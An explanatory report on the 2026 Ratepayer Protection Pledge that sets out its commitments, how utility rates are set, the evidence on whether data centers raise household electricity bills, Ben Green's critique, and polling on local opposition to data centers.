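# The 2026 Ratepayer Protection Pledge: why critics call it unenforceable, and the binding alternatives

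## What did the technology companies promise, and who decides what electricity costs?

In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a short document signed at the White House on 4 March 2026, seven American technology companies promised to pay for the electricity and grid equipment that their data centers need, so that the cost would not fall on other ratepayers. A ratepayer is anyone who pays a utility for power, though in this debate the word mostly means households and small businesses. A data center houses computer servers and the machinery that cools them, and the companies that run the largest ones are called hyperscalers. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report for Congress, cites a Department of Energy study that estimated data centers used about 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024. The study projected that their share would rise to between 9.5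 and 15.3 percent by 2030, with artificial intelligence accounting for much of the growth.

President Donald Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on 24 February. He said many Americans were worried that demand from AI data centers "could unfairly drive up their electric utility bills". He also said the major technology companies "have the obligation to provide for their own power needs" and could build power plants "as part of their factory", WHYY reported in *Trump said data centers should build their own power source*.

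The signing took place eight days later. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) each sent a senior executive, including Ruth Porat of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the wholesale power business, sat in the audience, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Delivers Remarks at an Energy Ratepayer Protection Roundtable* (2026). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was absent. It had published its own commitment on 11 February, as Power Magazine noted in *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. In July, Trump extended the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers, according to the EPA (2026).

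### The five commitments

The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* opens with the president calling on companies to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure, "no matter what". The companies then agree to protect consumers from price increases that data centers cause and to lower electricity costs in the long term, and the pledge lists five of the ways they will do this. The pledge is voluntary, and no statute or regulation backs it.

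In the first commitment, the companies promise to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation and electricity needed to meet their new demand, and to pay its full cost. The power must come from plants that are "new or otherwise additive", meaning they increase the total supply. A contract that took over the output of a plant already serving other customers would not do that. "Where possible", the companies will also add more capacity than they need.

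The pledge doesn't define the three verbs, but the ways data centers get power today suggest what they could cover. A company can put a power plant beside its data center, or run a dedicated line to one, so that the electricity never crosses the utility's network. This is called "behind-the-meter" generation. It can also sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a particular plant, which may be far away. The plant feeds its output into the grid, and the data center draws its supply from the grid in a separate transaction. Most data centers instead buy from the local utility, which serves them from the same mix of plants and over the same lines as its other retail customers. Lawson and colleagues expect developers to keep preferring this. They cite an analysis by the firm Cleanview, which found that only a quarter of planned data center capacity was to use behind-the-meter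 power. Of the behind-the-meter generation that developers had announced, 2.2 percent was running by the middle of 2026.

Trump described the pledge more narrowly than its text does. At the signing, he said the companies were "not going to be taking from the grid". The written commitment allows them to buy power as well as build plants, and the next two commitments would make little sense for a data center with no grid connection.

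Under the second commitment, companies will pay for all new "power delivery infrastructure upgrades" that their data centers require. Power delivery infrastructure is the lines, substations and transformers between the power plant and the customer. The commitment also covers "adequate network upgrade costs". Network upgrades strengthen the shared grid, sometimes far from the data center, to accommodate a large new customer.

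Under the third commitment, companies will "voluntarily negotiate" new, separate rate structures with their utilities and the relevant state governments wherever they build. They will then pay those rates for the power and related infrastructure brought online to serve them, "whether they use the electricity or not". Lawyers call this a take-or-pay obligation, and it is meant to protect against stranded costs. A utility that expects a large data center may have to build lines and substations years ahead, and those assets last for decades. If the data center never opens, or closes early, somebody else has to cover the costs that remain unpaid. The pledge leaves both the price and the length of the contract to negotiation.

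The fourth commitment, to hire local workers and set up training programs where the companies build, does not directly affect electricity prices. The fifth affects them at least in emergencies. It commits companies to coordinate with grid operators and, "whenever possible", make their backup generators available when power is scarce. Data centers keep these generators on site in case the grid fails, and most run on diesel, according to *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs* in Inside Climate News.

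Trump issued a proclamation on the same day, which the government published in the Federal Register on 9 March as Proclamation 11014, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In it, he declared that the pledge and its commitments "effectuate the national policy of the United States" and that seven leading technology companies had accepted the pledge's terms. The proclamation does not name the companies, but a White House fact sheet does, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The preamble of the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* has stronger wording than the pledge. It says the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs, while in the pledge they "agree to protect" consumers from price hikes.

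### How a utility's costs become a price

For most Americans, a state utility commission sets the price of electricity, not the president or the technology companies. Some states call it a public service commission or a corporation commission. The system dates to the early 1900s, when states gave each electric utility a monopoly on selling power in its territory. In return, the utility had to serve everyone there and get a state regulator's approval for what it charged. The commission also reviews much of what a utility wants to build.

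The legal standard is that rates must be "just and reasonable". To apply it, a commission first works out the revenue requirement, the total that the utility needs to collect in a year. NASUCA's *A Practical Guide to Utility Ratemaking* (2025), from the national association of the states' consumer advocates, defines this as enough to cover the utility's costs and give it "an opportunity for a reasonable rate of return". In its usual form the sum is:

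revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (rate base × allowed rate of return)

The rate base is the value of the plants, lines and other assets that the utility has paid for and not yet written off. Suppose a utility has a rate base of $2 billion, an allowed return of 7 percent, and $360 million a year in expenses, depreciation and taxes. Its revenue requirement is $360 million plus a $140 million return, or $500 million. If it then spends $200 million on substations and lines that will last 40 years, it needs to collect about $19 million more in the first year, before any extra tax. Of that, $14 million is the return on the new equipment and $5 million is depreciation. The allowed return isn't guaranteed, and a utility whose costs run over will earn less. But a utility that invests more, with the commission's approval, can normally expect to earn more.

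The next step, cost allocation, decides who pays the extra $19 million. NASUCA's *Utility Rate Setting Process* (2023) compares rate setting to a pie: the revenue requirement is its size, cost allocation is how to cut it, and rate design is how to collect the pieces. The commission divides the revenue requirement among rate classes, also called customer classes, which are groups of customers with similar characteristics who pay on the same terms. The South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff's *Electric Ratemaking Fundamentals* (2025) lists residential, commercial, industrial and lighting customers as the common classes. If a commission puts data centers in the general industrial class, their costs are spread among all the members of that class, and perhaps among other customers too. Giving data centers their own class makes it easier to see what they cost and to charge them for it. The "separate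 rate structures" in the third commitment are an arrangement of this kind.

The outcome goes into a tariff, which here means the approved, legally binding schedule of prices and terms on which a utility serves a class of customers. A large-load tariff covers very large customers and usually includes long contracts, minimum payments and collateral. Changing a tariff generally takes a formal proceeding that resembles a trial. The utility applies, the parties file evidence and briefs, and the commission holds a hearing and issues an order. A party that dislikes the order can ask for reconsideration and sometimes go to court. The parties may also settle during the proceeding.

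Utilities owned by cities, or by their customers through cooperatives or public power districts, are largely outside this system and often set their own rates. The Omaha Public Power District in Nebraska follows much the same steps as a commission would, according to its *How Rates are Set*, but it has no shareholders to pay.

### Monopoly states, competitive states and FERC

Most utilities were once vertically integrated, meaning one company owned the power plants, the high-voltage transmission lines and the local distribution wires. This is still usual in much of the Southeast and the West, where the state commission reviews the cost of all three together. In the late twentieth century, many other states restructured the industry with federal encouragement. Power plants in those states compete to sell their output, and in some, including Pennsylvania and Texas, customers can choose the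 company that sells them electricity. The wires remain a monopoly almost everywhere because companies don't want to build a second set.

In restructured regions, a grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale markets. The largest is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., and serves more than 65 million people. PJM runs an energy market and a capacity market, an auction in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. How the auction price affects household bills depends on the local utility. According to Power Magazine, utilities that own no plants generally pass capacity costs on to their customers, and such utilities serve most of Maryland and Pennsylvania. Virginia is also in PJM, but its main utility, Dominion Energy, still owns power plants, which shields its customers from much of the change in the auction price.

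Under the Federal Power Act of 1935, FERC regulates interstate transmission of electricity and wholesale sales, meaning sales to buyers who will resell the power. It does not regulate retail sales or approve the construction of power plants. As the law firm Pillsbury points out, a data center that draws as much electricity as a city is still a retail customer under state oversight, as steel mills and refineries have been for decades, because it uses the power itself rather than reselling it.

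FERC still has considerable influence over household bills. It sets the rates for interstate transmission, which utilities generally pass on in full, and it approves the rules of the wholesale markets, including PJM's capacity auction. In a restructured state, a retail rate therefore combines wholesale generation and transmission costs, which FERC oversees, distribution costs, which the state commission oversees, and any other charges the state has approved, such as help for low-income customers. FERC has no authority over wholesale rates in most of Texas, because the grid there does not exchange power with its neighbors.

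The growth of data centers has strained the boundary. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or change their terms for large loads, which are customers with very high power demand. It committed to guarding against cost shifting (charging one group for costs that another has caused) among transmission customers, and left the states to prevent it among retail customers. On 9 October it rejected most of a plan by PJM to curtail large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators had filed their answers to the June orders by mid-November (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

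Because of this division, the companies cannot carry out most of the pledge alone. A rate that a company negotiates with a regulated utility under the third commitment ordinarily needs the state commission's approval. For the upgrades in the second commitment, the state commission decides who pays for local distribution equipment, while FERC governs how the cost of interstate transmission lines is shared. States decide where a new power plant may be built, and in the restructured regions the grid operator determines when it can connect, under rules that FERC approves. The day after the signing, the state commissions' national association, NARUC (2026), thanked the president for recognizing that states and their commissions "have a responsibility to establish rate designs and contract terms" that keep data center costs away from other customers.

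## How do data centers affect other people's electricity bills, and by how much?

A data center can add to other people's bills in four ways. The utility may average the cost of new plants and wires into everyone's rates. It may give the data center a discount and recover the difference from its other customers. It may build for a data center that never opens or soon leaves, and other customers then cover the cost. And where there is a wholesale market, the extra demand can raise the price of power for every buyer, whatever the data center itself pays. But a large customer can also lower other people's rates, because much of a utility's cost is fixed and can be spread over more sales.

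### Sharing the cost of plants and wires

Suppose a utility needs to collect $1 billion a year and sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Assume for simplicity that it charges all customers the same rate, 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then adds 3 TWh of demand. The new rate depends on how much the utility has to spend to serve the data center.

| Situation | Yearly cost | Yearly sales | Average rate per kWh |
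|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1.00 billion | 10 TWh | 10.00 cents |
| Serving it costs $450 million a year | $1.45 billion | 13 TWh | 11.15 cents |
| Serving it costs $200 million a year | $1.20 billion | 13 TWh | 9.23 cents |
| The utility commits to the $450 million, then the data center leaves | $1.45 billion | 10 TWh | 14.50 cents |

A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month starts with a bill of $100. It pays $111.50 if the newcomer is expensive to serve, and $92.30 if it is cheap. The dividing line is $300 million a year, because at that cost the data center's power works out at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same as everyone else's. In general, the average rate falls when:

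added yearly cost ÷ added sales < old yearly cost ÷ old sales

Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, often on hot summer afternoons, so many of their plants and lines run well below their limits for most of the year. A data center that can use this spare capacity brings in revenue and adds little cost beyond fuel. Once the spare capacity is used up, the utility has to build more, and new equipment tends to cost more than existing equipment, which customers have partly paid off through their rates.

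Some utilities expect data centers to save other customers money. Executives of Entergy, which serves parts of the South, said in February that its data center agreements could produce about $5 billion in "rate offsets" over the life of the contracts. S&P Global reported that this would be worth more than $5 a month to the average residential customer.

The table exaggerates how far costs spread, because real utilities have rate classes. If the commission put the expensive data center in its own class and assigned it the full $450 million, the data center would pay 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and everyone else would still pay 10. Assigning the full cost is hard in practice, especially for transmission lines that serve a whole region. Customers in seven PJM states are covering $4.4 billion in data center transmission upgrades for 2022 to 2024, according to *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, an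 article from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center. R Street Institute's *Growing electricity use lowers rates until it doesn't* concludes that growth can hold rates down only if large customers pay for the power and the wires they use.

### Discounts, stranded costs and unshared savings

Utilities in different regions compete to attract data centers, sometimes by offering special contracts priced below the standard tariff. In *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper, Martin and Peskoe (2025) investigated how utilities can fund these discounts by spreading the cost across the public's rates.

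Whether a low price amounts to a subsidy depends on what it costs to serve the data center. Suppose the utility in the example agrees to charge the data center 8 cents, which brings in $240 million a year. If the data center costs $450 million to serve, the other customers have to cover the missing $210 million, and their rate rises to 12.1 cents. If it costs $200 million, the contract brings in $40 million more than the cost of service, and the others' rate could fall to 9.6 cents. An outsider therefore needs to know both the price and the cost of service to judge a special contract, but utilities often ask commissions to keep the terms confidential.

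Stranded costs produce the worst outcome in the table, a rate of 14.5 cents. That figure assumes the utility still has to cover the full $450 million after the data center is gone. If $150 million of it were for fuel, the utility could stop buying that fuel, and the rate would be 13 cents. The other $300 million would be payments on plants and lines that the remaining customers don't need.

The risk is serious because nobody knows how many of the planned data centers will be built. Developers apply in several places at once, hoping for a good deal, and don't intend to build every project. For this reason, Kay, Kilian and Taylor treat planned data centers as options rather than commitments in *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They also note that the fees for connecting a large load tend to be modest,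 so existing customers pay for much of the grid's expansion. Many states now require minimum payments in large-load tariffs to shift this risk back to the data center.

When a data center is cheap to serve, the savings may not reach other customers until a commission next resets the utility's rates, which can take years. Until then, the utility in the example would go on charging 10 cents per kWh. It would collect $1.3 billion a year from sales of 13 TWh, against costs of $1.2 billion, and its shareholders would gain $100 million a year that lower rates could have returned to customers. Edward Burgess argued in Utility Dive in November 2026 that some utilities keep the savings from higher sales.

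### Higher prices in wholesale markets

Even if a commission charges a data center the full cost of the plants and wires that serve it, the data center can still raise other customers' bills by pushing up the wholesale price of energy. In a wholesale market, the grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, then more expensive ones until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price that every plant running in that hour receives.

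Running costs can rise sharply from one power plant to the next. *Processing Power*, a Dallas Fed working paper by Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), calculated the 2025 running costs of 3,368 American generating units. The average was about $31 per megawatt-hour for coal, $47 for natural gas and $356 for oil.

Imagine a region that needs 10,000 megawatt-hours in a certain hour and can get them all from plants that cost $31 per megawatt-hour or less to run. A data center adds 500 megawatt-hours, so the operator has to call on a gas plant at $47. The data center pays $23,500 for its own power, which covers the gas plant's running cost. But the price has risen by $16 for everyone, and the other buyers now pay $160,000 more for the same power. That money goes to the owners of the cheaper plants, whose costs haven't changed.

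Kay and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the extra payments generators receive because of data centers are such transfers. The effect is much weaker in states with vertically integrated utilities, where customers pay the cost of running their utility's own plants. There, only the gas plant's $23,500 is added to customers' total bill, and the data center pays part of it. In the longer run, high prices also encourage companies to build new plants, which brings prices back down, though customers indirectly pay for those plants.

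Capacity auctions work the same way. In PJM, the price of capacity rose from $269.92 per megawatt-day for the 2025/2026 delivery year to $333.44 for 2027/2028, the most the rules allowed, according to S&P Global.

### What studies of past prices found

Household electricity has become more expensive, but data centers are only one possible cause. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, 2026), a Columbia University literature review, reports that average US prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose faster in 2025 for reasons that varied by region. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that retail prices nationwide rose 2.5 percent after inflation in 2025, according to *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* (Storrow, 2026). The laboratory's researchers had earlier named two large causes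 that have little to do with data centers: replacing aging poles and wires, and damage from extreme weather. They also found that rates had tended to rise less in states where demand grew, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*.

That correlation doesn't settle much, because developers prefer places with cheap power, so a state could have many data centers because its prices were already low. *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026), from the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, found no statistically significant link between the number of data centers in a state and either the level or the growth of its electricity prices. It has the same problem, and it also counts a small server hall the same as a campus that uses as much power as a city.

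Several research teams have tried to isolate the effect of data centers, and they disagree even about its direction.

*Who Pays for Growth* (2026) is a working paper by Meeks, Pless and colleagues from MIT's Center for Energy and Environmental Policy Research. They matched the arrival of data centers across the United States between 2010 and 2024 with the affected utilities' prices, investments and regulatory decisions, and found that the data centers raised average retail rates by 2.7 percent and residential rates by 2.1 percent. At the July 2026 average residential price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, 2.1 percent comes to a little under $4 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

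The effect varied widely by type of utility and market. Average retail prices rose 5.6 percent for investor-owned utilities. The increase was smaller for publicly owned utilities, and cooperatives showed none, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The effect was larger in restructured markets, where data centers can raise bills through wholesale prices. Meeks and colleagues also found that utilities invested more and regulators authorized larger rate bases, while prices rose less where the existing system was used more fully. These findings are consistent with the example of the invented utility.

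Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, found a smaller effect on households. They studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that served them between 2020 and 2025. The Kleinman Center's project page, *Watts Behind the AI Revolution*, lists two methods. Difference-in-differences compares price changes at utilities that gained data centers with price changes at those that did not. Synthetic control estimates what would have happened without the data center, using a weighted blend of other utilities that matches the one under study before the data center arrives.

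According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, the team estimated that new data centers raised industrial prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour and residential prices by $1.70. For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, that is $1.70, or about 4 percent of the price increase over the period. (It is not 4 percent of the bill.)

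The team also separated data centers by owner. It found no discernible price increase from those owned by major technology companies, but it did find one from colocation centers, which rent space to other businesses. The distinction matters because the pledge's first signatories were mostly hyperscalers, but it is imprecise because large technology companies also rent space in colocation centers. Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026, and the team received no research funding from the companies it discusses.

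EPRI, a research institute owned by utilities, got the opposite result. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026) examined state-level prices from 2015 to 2024 using instrumental variables. This method uses only the data center growth explained by a factor that influences where data centers go but has no other effect on electricity prices. That should remove the bias from developers choosing states with cheap electricity. EPRI's researchers estimated that every 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. They calculated that data centers reduced the average residential customer's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, but caution that supply shortages could reverse the effect.

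The MIT and EPRI results are hard to reconcile, but they measure slightly different things. Meeks and colleagues looked at what happens when data centers arrive in a utility's territory, while EPRI looked at growth in a whole state's capacity. The arrival of data centers may set off a round of investment that raises rates, and later growth may spread the cost over more sales. A state average also includes customers of utilities with no data centers. An instrumental-variables estimate depends on the assumption that the instrument affects prices only through data centers, which no statistical test can fully confirm.

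Other studies have found little effect, or a possible benefit. New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, compared household bills in New Jersey and found no statistically significant effect at the utility level, where rates are set. One estimate was an increase of $0.35 a month, and another was a decrease of about $2.00. Amazon commissioned a study from the consulting firm E3, which compared what individual data centers pay with what they cost to serve. E3 found no evidence that other customers were subsidizing the facilities it examined, and said that such facilities could even benefit those customers. It warned that this could change if utilities failed to keep up with the pace and scale of growth.

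Much of this work uses methods that detect local costs well but often miss costs that spread through a regional market. If demand in northern Virginia raises the price of capacity across PJM, a household in New Jersey pays more even if there is no data center nearby. A comparison between two New Jersey utilities would show no difference, because customers of both pay the higher price. Comparing what one data center pays with the cost of serving it would also miss the increase.

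The other weakness is that the MIT and EPRI data end in 2024, before PJM's first record capacity price took effect in June 2025. Even before then, Berkeley Lab's finding that demand growth goes with lower rates did not hold in PJM. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review funded by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, acknowledges this exception.

### Estimates for the wholesale markets

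Researchers have to simulate the market with and without data centers to capture the regional effect. Kay, Reaser and Taylor did this for the continental United States. They worked out the running cost and available capacity of each fossil-fuel plant, found the cheapest way to meet demand in every hour, and then repeated this with the data centers' estimated demand removed. In the current version of their paper, revised in October 2026, they estimate that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9 percent nationally and 15.0 percent in northern Virginia by 2025.

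The March version gave a national range of 2 to 6 percent. It held power flows between regions at their historical levels, while the revision lets 23 regional markets trade over lines of limited capacity. Trade spreads the price increase to regions with few data centers.

These figures about the past are estimates from a model, because nobody publishes each data center's hourly power use. In the data behind the March version, only about two-thirds of data centers reported their maximum demand, and Kay and colleagues had to estimate the rest. That version also showed that the number of data centers is a poor predictor of their effect on prices. Texas had the country's second-largest concentration, but data centers had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour to its wholesale prices, probably because companies there were building new supply so quickly.

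Wholesale power makes up about half of the retail price, according to Kay, Kilian and Taylor. A 6.9 percent rise in wholesale prices would therefore add around 3.5 percent to the average retail rate if utilities passed on all of it. This estimate excludes the cost of new wires and any saving from spreading fixed costs over more sales.

The most detailed estimate for PJM comes from its independent market monitor, a watchdog that reviews the markets' results. The monitor recalculated the 2025/2026 capacity auction without data center demand and attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centers. The industry-funded E3 review also attributes at least part of that year's jump in capacity prices to growth in demand, mainly from data centers.

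The monitor also reported that PJM's total wholesale costs rose 56 percent in 2025, to $80.5 billion. E&E News attributed the increase to current and planned data centers, in an article reproduced in Climate Power's *ICYMI*. Total costs also depend on fuel prices and the amount of power sold, so the full increase should not be attributed to data centers. Even so, NRDC's *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight* argues that energy prices may have mattered more than the more widely discussed capacity auctions.

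### Did prices near data centers rise by 267 percent?

The public debate also includes a far larger figure than any of these, a claim that electricity prices near data centers have risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. The Kleinman Center's article on the pledge repeats the figure as a rise in "electricity prices" and attributes it to new infrastructure and higher demand combined.

The 267 percent increase is in wholesale prices, not household rates. It comes from a September 2025 Bloomberg News analysis that compared wholesale prices at thousands of points on the grid with those of five years earlier. If a household's rate had risen that much, a $100 bill would have become $367, but average retail prices roughly followed inflation over most of that period.

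The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Don't Blame the Data Centers* explains why a spike in wholesale prices at one point on the network barely moves retail rates. Each of these points, called nodes, has its own wholesale price. A price zone contains hundreds of nodes, and a utility's retail rate is an average that can span several zones. At the nodes in California, the center did find that the arrival of a data center was associated with an increase in grid congestion costs of $1.45 to $2.30 per megawatt-hour (about 0.15 to 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour).

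The 267 percent figure is real, but it doesn't measure how much data centers have affected anyone's bill. "As much as" means that it is the most extreme case, not a typical one. The comparison also starts in 2020, when the pandemic had depressed both demand and fuel prices, so some of the increase would have happened without new data centers.

### Projections to 2030

Forecasts are generally higher than estimates of past effects, and they depend heavily on how many of the announced data centers open. In their preferred scenario, Kay and colleagues expect data centers to raise national wholesale prices by 12.3 percent by 2028, compared with a future without them. Using the same rough conversion as before, that would raise retail rates by about 6 percent.

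News reports have often quoted a much higher number from the same researchers. Sadasivam wrote in the Grist article *Data centers are straining the grid* that wholesale prices could rise by as much as 50 percent. That figure comes from the March version's extreme scenario, in which developers build everything they have announced and run it at full power around the clock. The researchers called that scenario highly improbable, and the October revision replaced the March figures.

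In the federal Energy Information Administration's high-demand case for 2027, wholesale prices at a major Texas trading point would be nearly 79 percent above the baseline of $47.39 per megawatt-hour, while those in PJM would be only about 4 percent higher, according to Construction Owners' *Data centers may spike Texas power prices*. PJM has more connections to neighboring grids and more coal and gas plants to draw on, whereas the Texas grid is largely isolated. PJM households still face rising costs, however, from the separate capacity auction.

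Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, estimated how data centers would affect what Texas households pay for electricity. They assumed that all 371 data center projects announced in the state would be running by 2030, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts. They then modeled which power plants and transmission lines would be added, how wholesale prices would change between May and October, and how the cost of new transmission would be divided.

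In the main case, which uses 2023 weather, residential costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and transmission charges for the other 32 percent. With weather from other recent years, the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Zhou and colleagues also estimated that the increase would fall to 0.92 cents if companies could build gas plants next to the data centers, mostly because wholesale prices would rise less. If data centers did not share in the cost of transmission, the increase would be 1.87 cents. In this model, the location of new power plants matters more to households than how transmission costs are divided, which is what regulators control most directly.

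The consulting firm ICF has projected that residential rates will rise by 15 to 40 percent by 2030, depending on the region. That projection includes demand from factories, electric vehicles and other sources, so it doesn't isolate the effect of data centers. For Virginia, the American Enterprise Institute's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* cites a middle projection of 7 percent and a high one of 25 percent. The research it cites also found that data centers in the state had covered their costs so far, but that this might not last without a change in policy.

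All these forecasts could be too high if the demand doesn't appear. TechRadar's *The storm is here* reports that the Texas grid operator has called its own long-term demand forecasts "likely overstated". But the price increase would shrink less than the demand. When Zhou and colleagues assumed that only a quarter of the announced demand would arrive, the part of the increase that comes through wholesale prices fell by about 40%, from 1.12 cents to 0.67.

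## What did Ben Green argue, and was he right about the public mood?

On 13 March 2026, nine days after the signing, Tech Policy Press published *The Public is Getting Fed Up With Data Centers*, an essay by Ben Green, an assistant professor at the University of Michigan's School of Information. Green (2026) spends one sentence on the pledge's weaknesses, saying it is unlikely to work because it is nonbinding and "does not specify the mechanisms for achieving the stated goals". He is more interested in why the signing took place, and sees it as a concession that public opinion had turned against data centers. He agrees with Trump, who said at the signing that the technology companies "need some PR help".

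Most of the essay makes two other arguments. The first is that people have good reasons to resent data centers. Green denies that opponents are just NIMBYs ("not in my backyard"), people who object to a project because it is near them. He says data centers raise their neighbors' electricity prices, because utilities pass on the cost of upgrades and often give data centers discounts, many of them secret. He says data centers also keep coal plants open, pollute the air with gas generators and use water in places that are short of it. In return, he argues, a community gets construction work that soon ends and a few jobs that are mostly low-paid and temporary. Residents also resent large companies overriding their wishes.

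Green's second argument is that Democrats would win votes by opposing data centers. He thinks the issue fits what the party already says about affordability, the climate and workers, and appeals to voters in rural areas and Republican states. He complains that leading Democrats have embraced the industry instead. Joe Biden signed an order supporting data center construction in his last days as president, and Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, signed two bills that gave data centers tax breaks. Green warns that Republicans might take the issue from Democrats if they are slow to act.

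The essay doesn't offer an alternative to the pledge. Green mentions that voters are demanding moratoria, or temporary bans on construction. He says there are "plenty of policies" that would slow the growth of data centers and stop companies from passing their costs to the public, but he doesn't say what they are or how they would protect ratepayers. The one bill he praises, which California's governor vetoed, would have made data centers report their water use.

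Green also writes that consumers' electricity rates have more than doubled in five years in areas near data centers, citing "one recent report". This is almost certainly wrong. The claim closely resembles Bloomberg's figure of 267 percent, which is for wholesale prices, not household rates.

### The University of Michigan report

Green's list of harms comes from *What Happens When Data Centers Come to Town?* (Nguyen and Green, 2025), a report he wrote with Terry Nguyen in partnership with the Michigan Environmental Justice Coalition. The report summarizes existing evidence from news coverage, legislation and official statistics. Nguyen and Green did not survey residents or build a statistical model.

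Nguyen and Green point out that residential electricity rates in Michigan have risen 25 percent since the company Switch built a data center there in 2017. But consumer prices overall rose about as much in that time, and the comparison can't show what rates would have been without the data center. They make similar comparisons for places in Illinois and Louisiana where Meta had signed contracts to buy power. None of the better studies published since they wrote supports attributing a state's entire increase to data centers.

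Some of the report's figures are also unreliable. Nguyen and Green say that Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, uses 980 million gallons of water a year, as much as 4 million homes. That works out to 245 gallons per home a year, or less than a gallon a day. They also say a single data center can consume "up to 2 megawatt hours", which is an amount of energy rather than a rate of use. Elsewhere they describe a Meta facility in Nebraska that uses nearly as much power as a 644-megawatt coal plant can produce.

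The evidence on jobs is stronger. Nguyen and Green report that tax breaks meant to create rural jobs in Washington State cost more than $300 million in revenue, and that the data centers that benefited needed few staff. Developers of a proposed data center in Genesee County sought at least $167 million in tax breaks for 200 jobs, or more than $830,000 per job.

Data centers that create few jobs can still benefit a community. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) argues that they can offer substantial value through property taxes and negotiated benefit agreements. How much they pay depends on the state. Nguyen and Green note that in Michigan, data centers that receive the tax break still owe tax on land and buildings, but not on machinery and computers, which are among their most valuable assets.

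Unlike the essay, the report names policies. It describes a California bill, SB 57, that in its original form would have put data centers on a special tariff. They would have had to sign 12-year contracts covering transmission and distribution costs, pay exit fees if they left early and pay in advance for grid upgrades. A Virginia bill, SB 1234, would have barred utilities from charging other customers for distribution equipment built for data centers. But Nguyen and Green most strongly recommend Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, which requires energy audits, efficiency standards and public reporting. Those rules could reduce the power a data center uses, but they don't determine how a utility divides its costs among customers.

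### What the polls found

Green was right that most Americans didn't want a data center nearby. Gallup first asked about the subject while he was writing. Its *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent of respondents opposed building AI data centers in their local area, including 48 percent who were strongly opposed. Gallup modeled the question on one it has asked about nuclear power plants since 2001. In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a local nuclear plant, and opposition has never exceeded 63 percent in Gallup's polling on that question.

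Most Republicans, most independents and most Democrats were opposed, though strong opposition was more common among Democrats (56 percent) than Republicans (39 percent). Total opposition varied little by age, income, education or whether people lived in urban or rural areas.

The level of opposition depends on how a pollster asks. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49 percent opposed in a February and March survey, compared with 71 percent in a Gallup survey at around the same time. Annenberg's respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and in its next survey a quarter did. Gallup's results left little room for a middle answer, and some of the people it counted as opposed probably had no firm opinion until they were asked.

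Repeating the same question gives better evidence of a change. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that in the center's second survey, of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July, opposition had risen 12 points to 61 percent and support had fallen from 21 to 14 percent. By October, a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) found similar levels. Opposition was higher still among people who voted in the November midterms, at 76 percent in the CBS News exit poll. That figure comes from Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), an analysis of the election by the creator of a website that tracked local data center measures.

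| Poll | Date in 2026 | Opposed to a data center nearby | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 71% | about 25% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first survey | February–March | 49% | 21% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second survey | 16 June–19 July | 61% | 14% |
| CNBC, quoted by Political Wire | October | 63% | 13% |
| CBS News exit poll, quoted by Lundry | November | 76% | not given |

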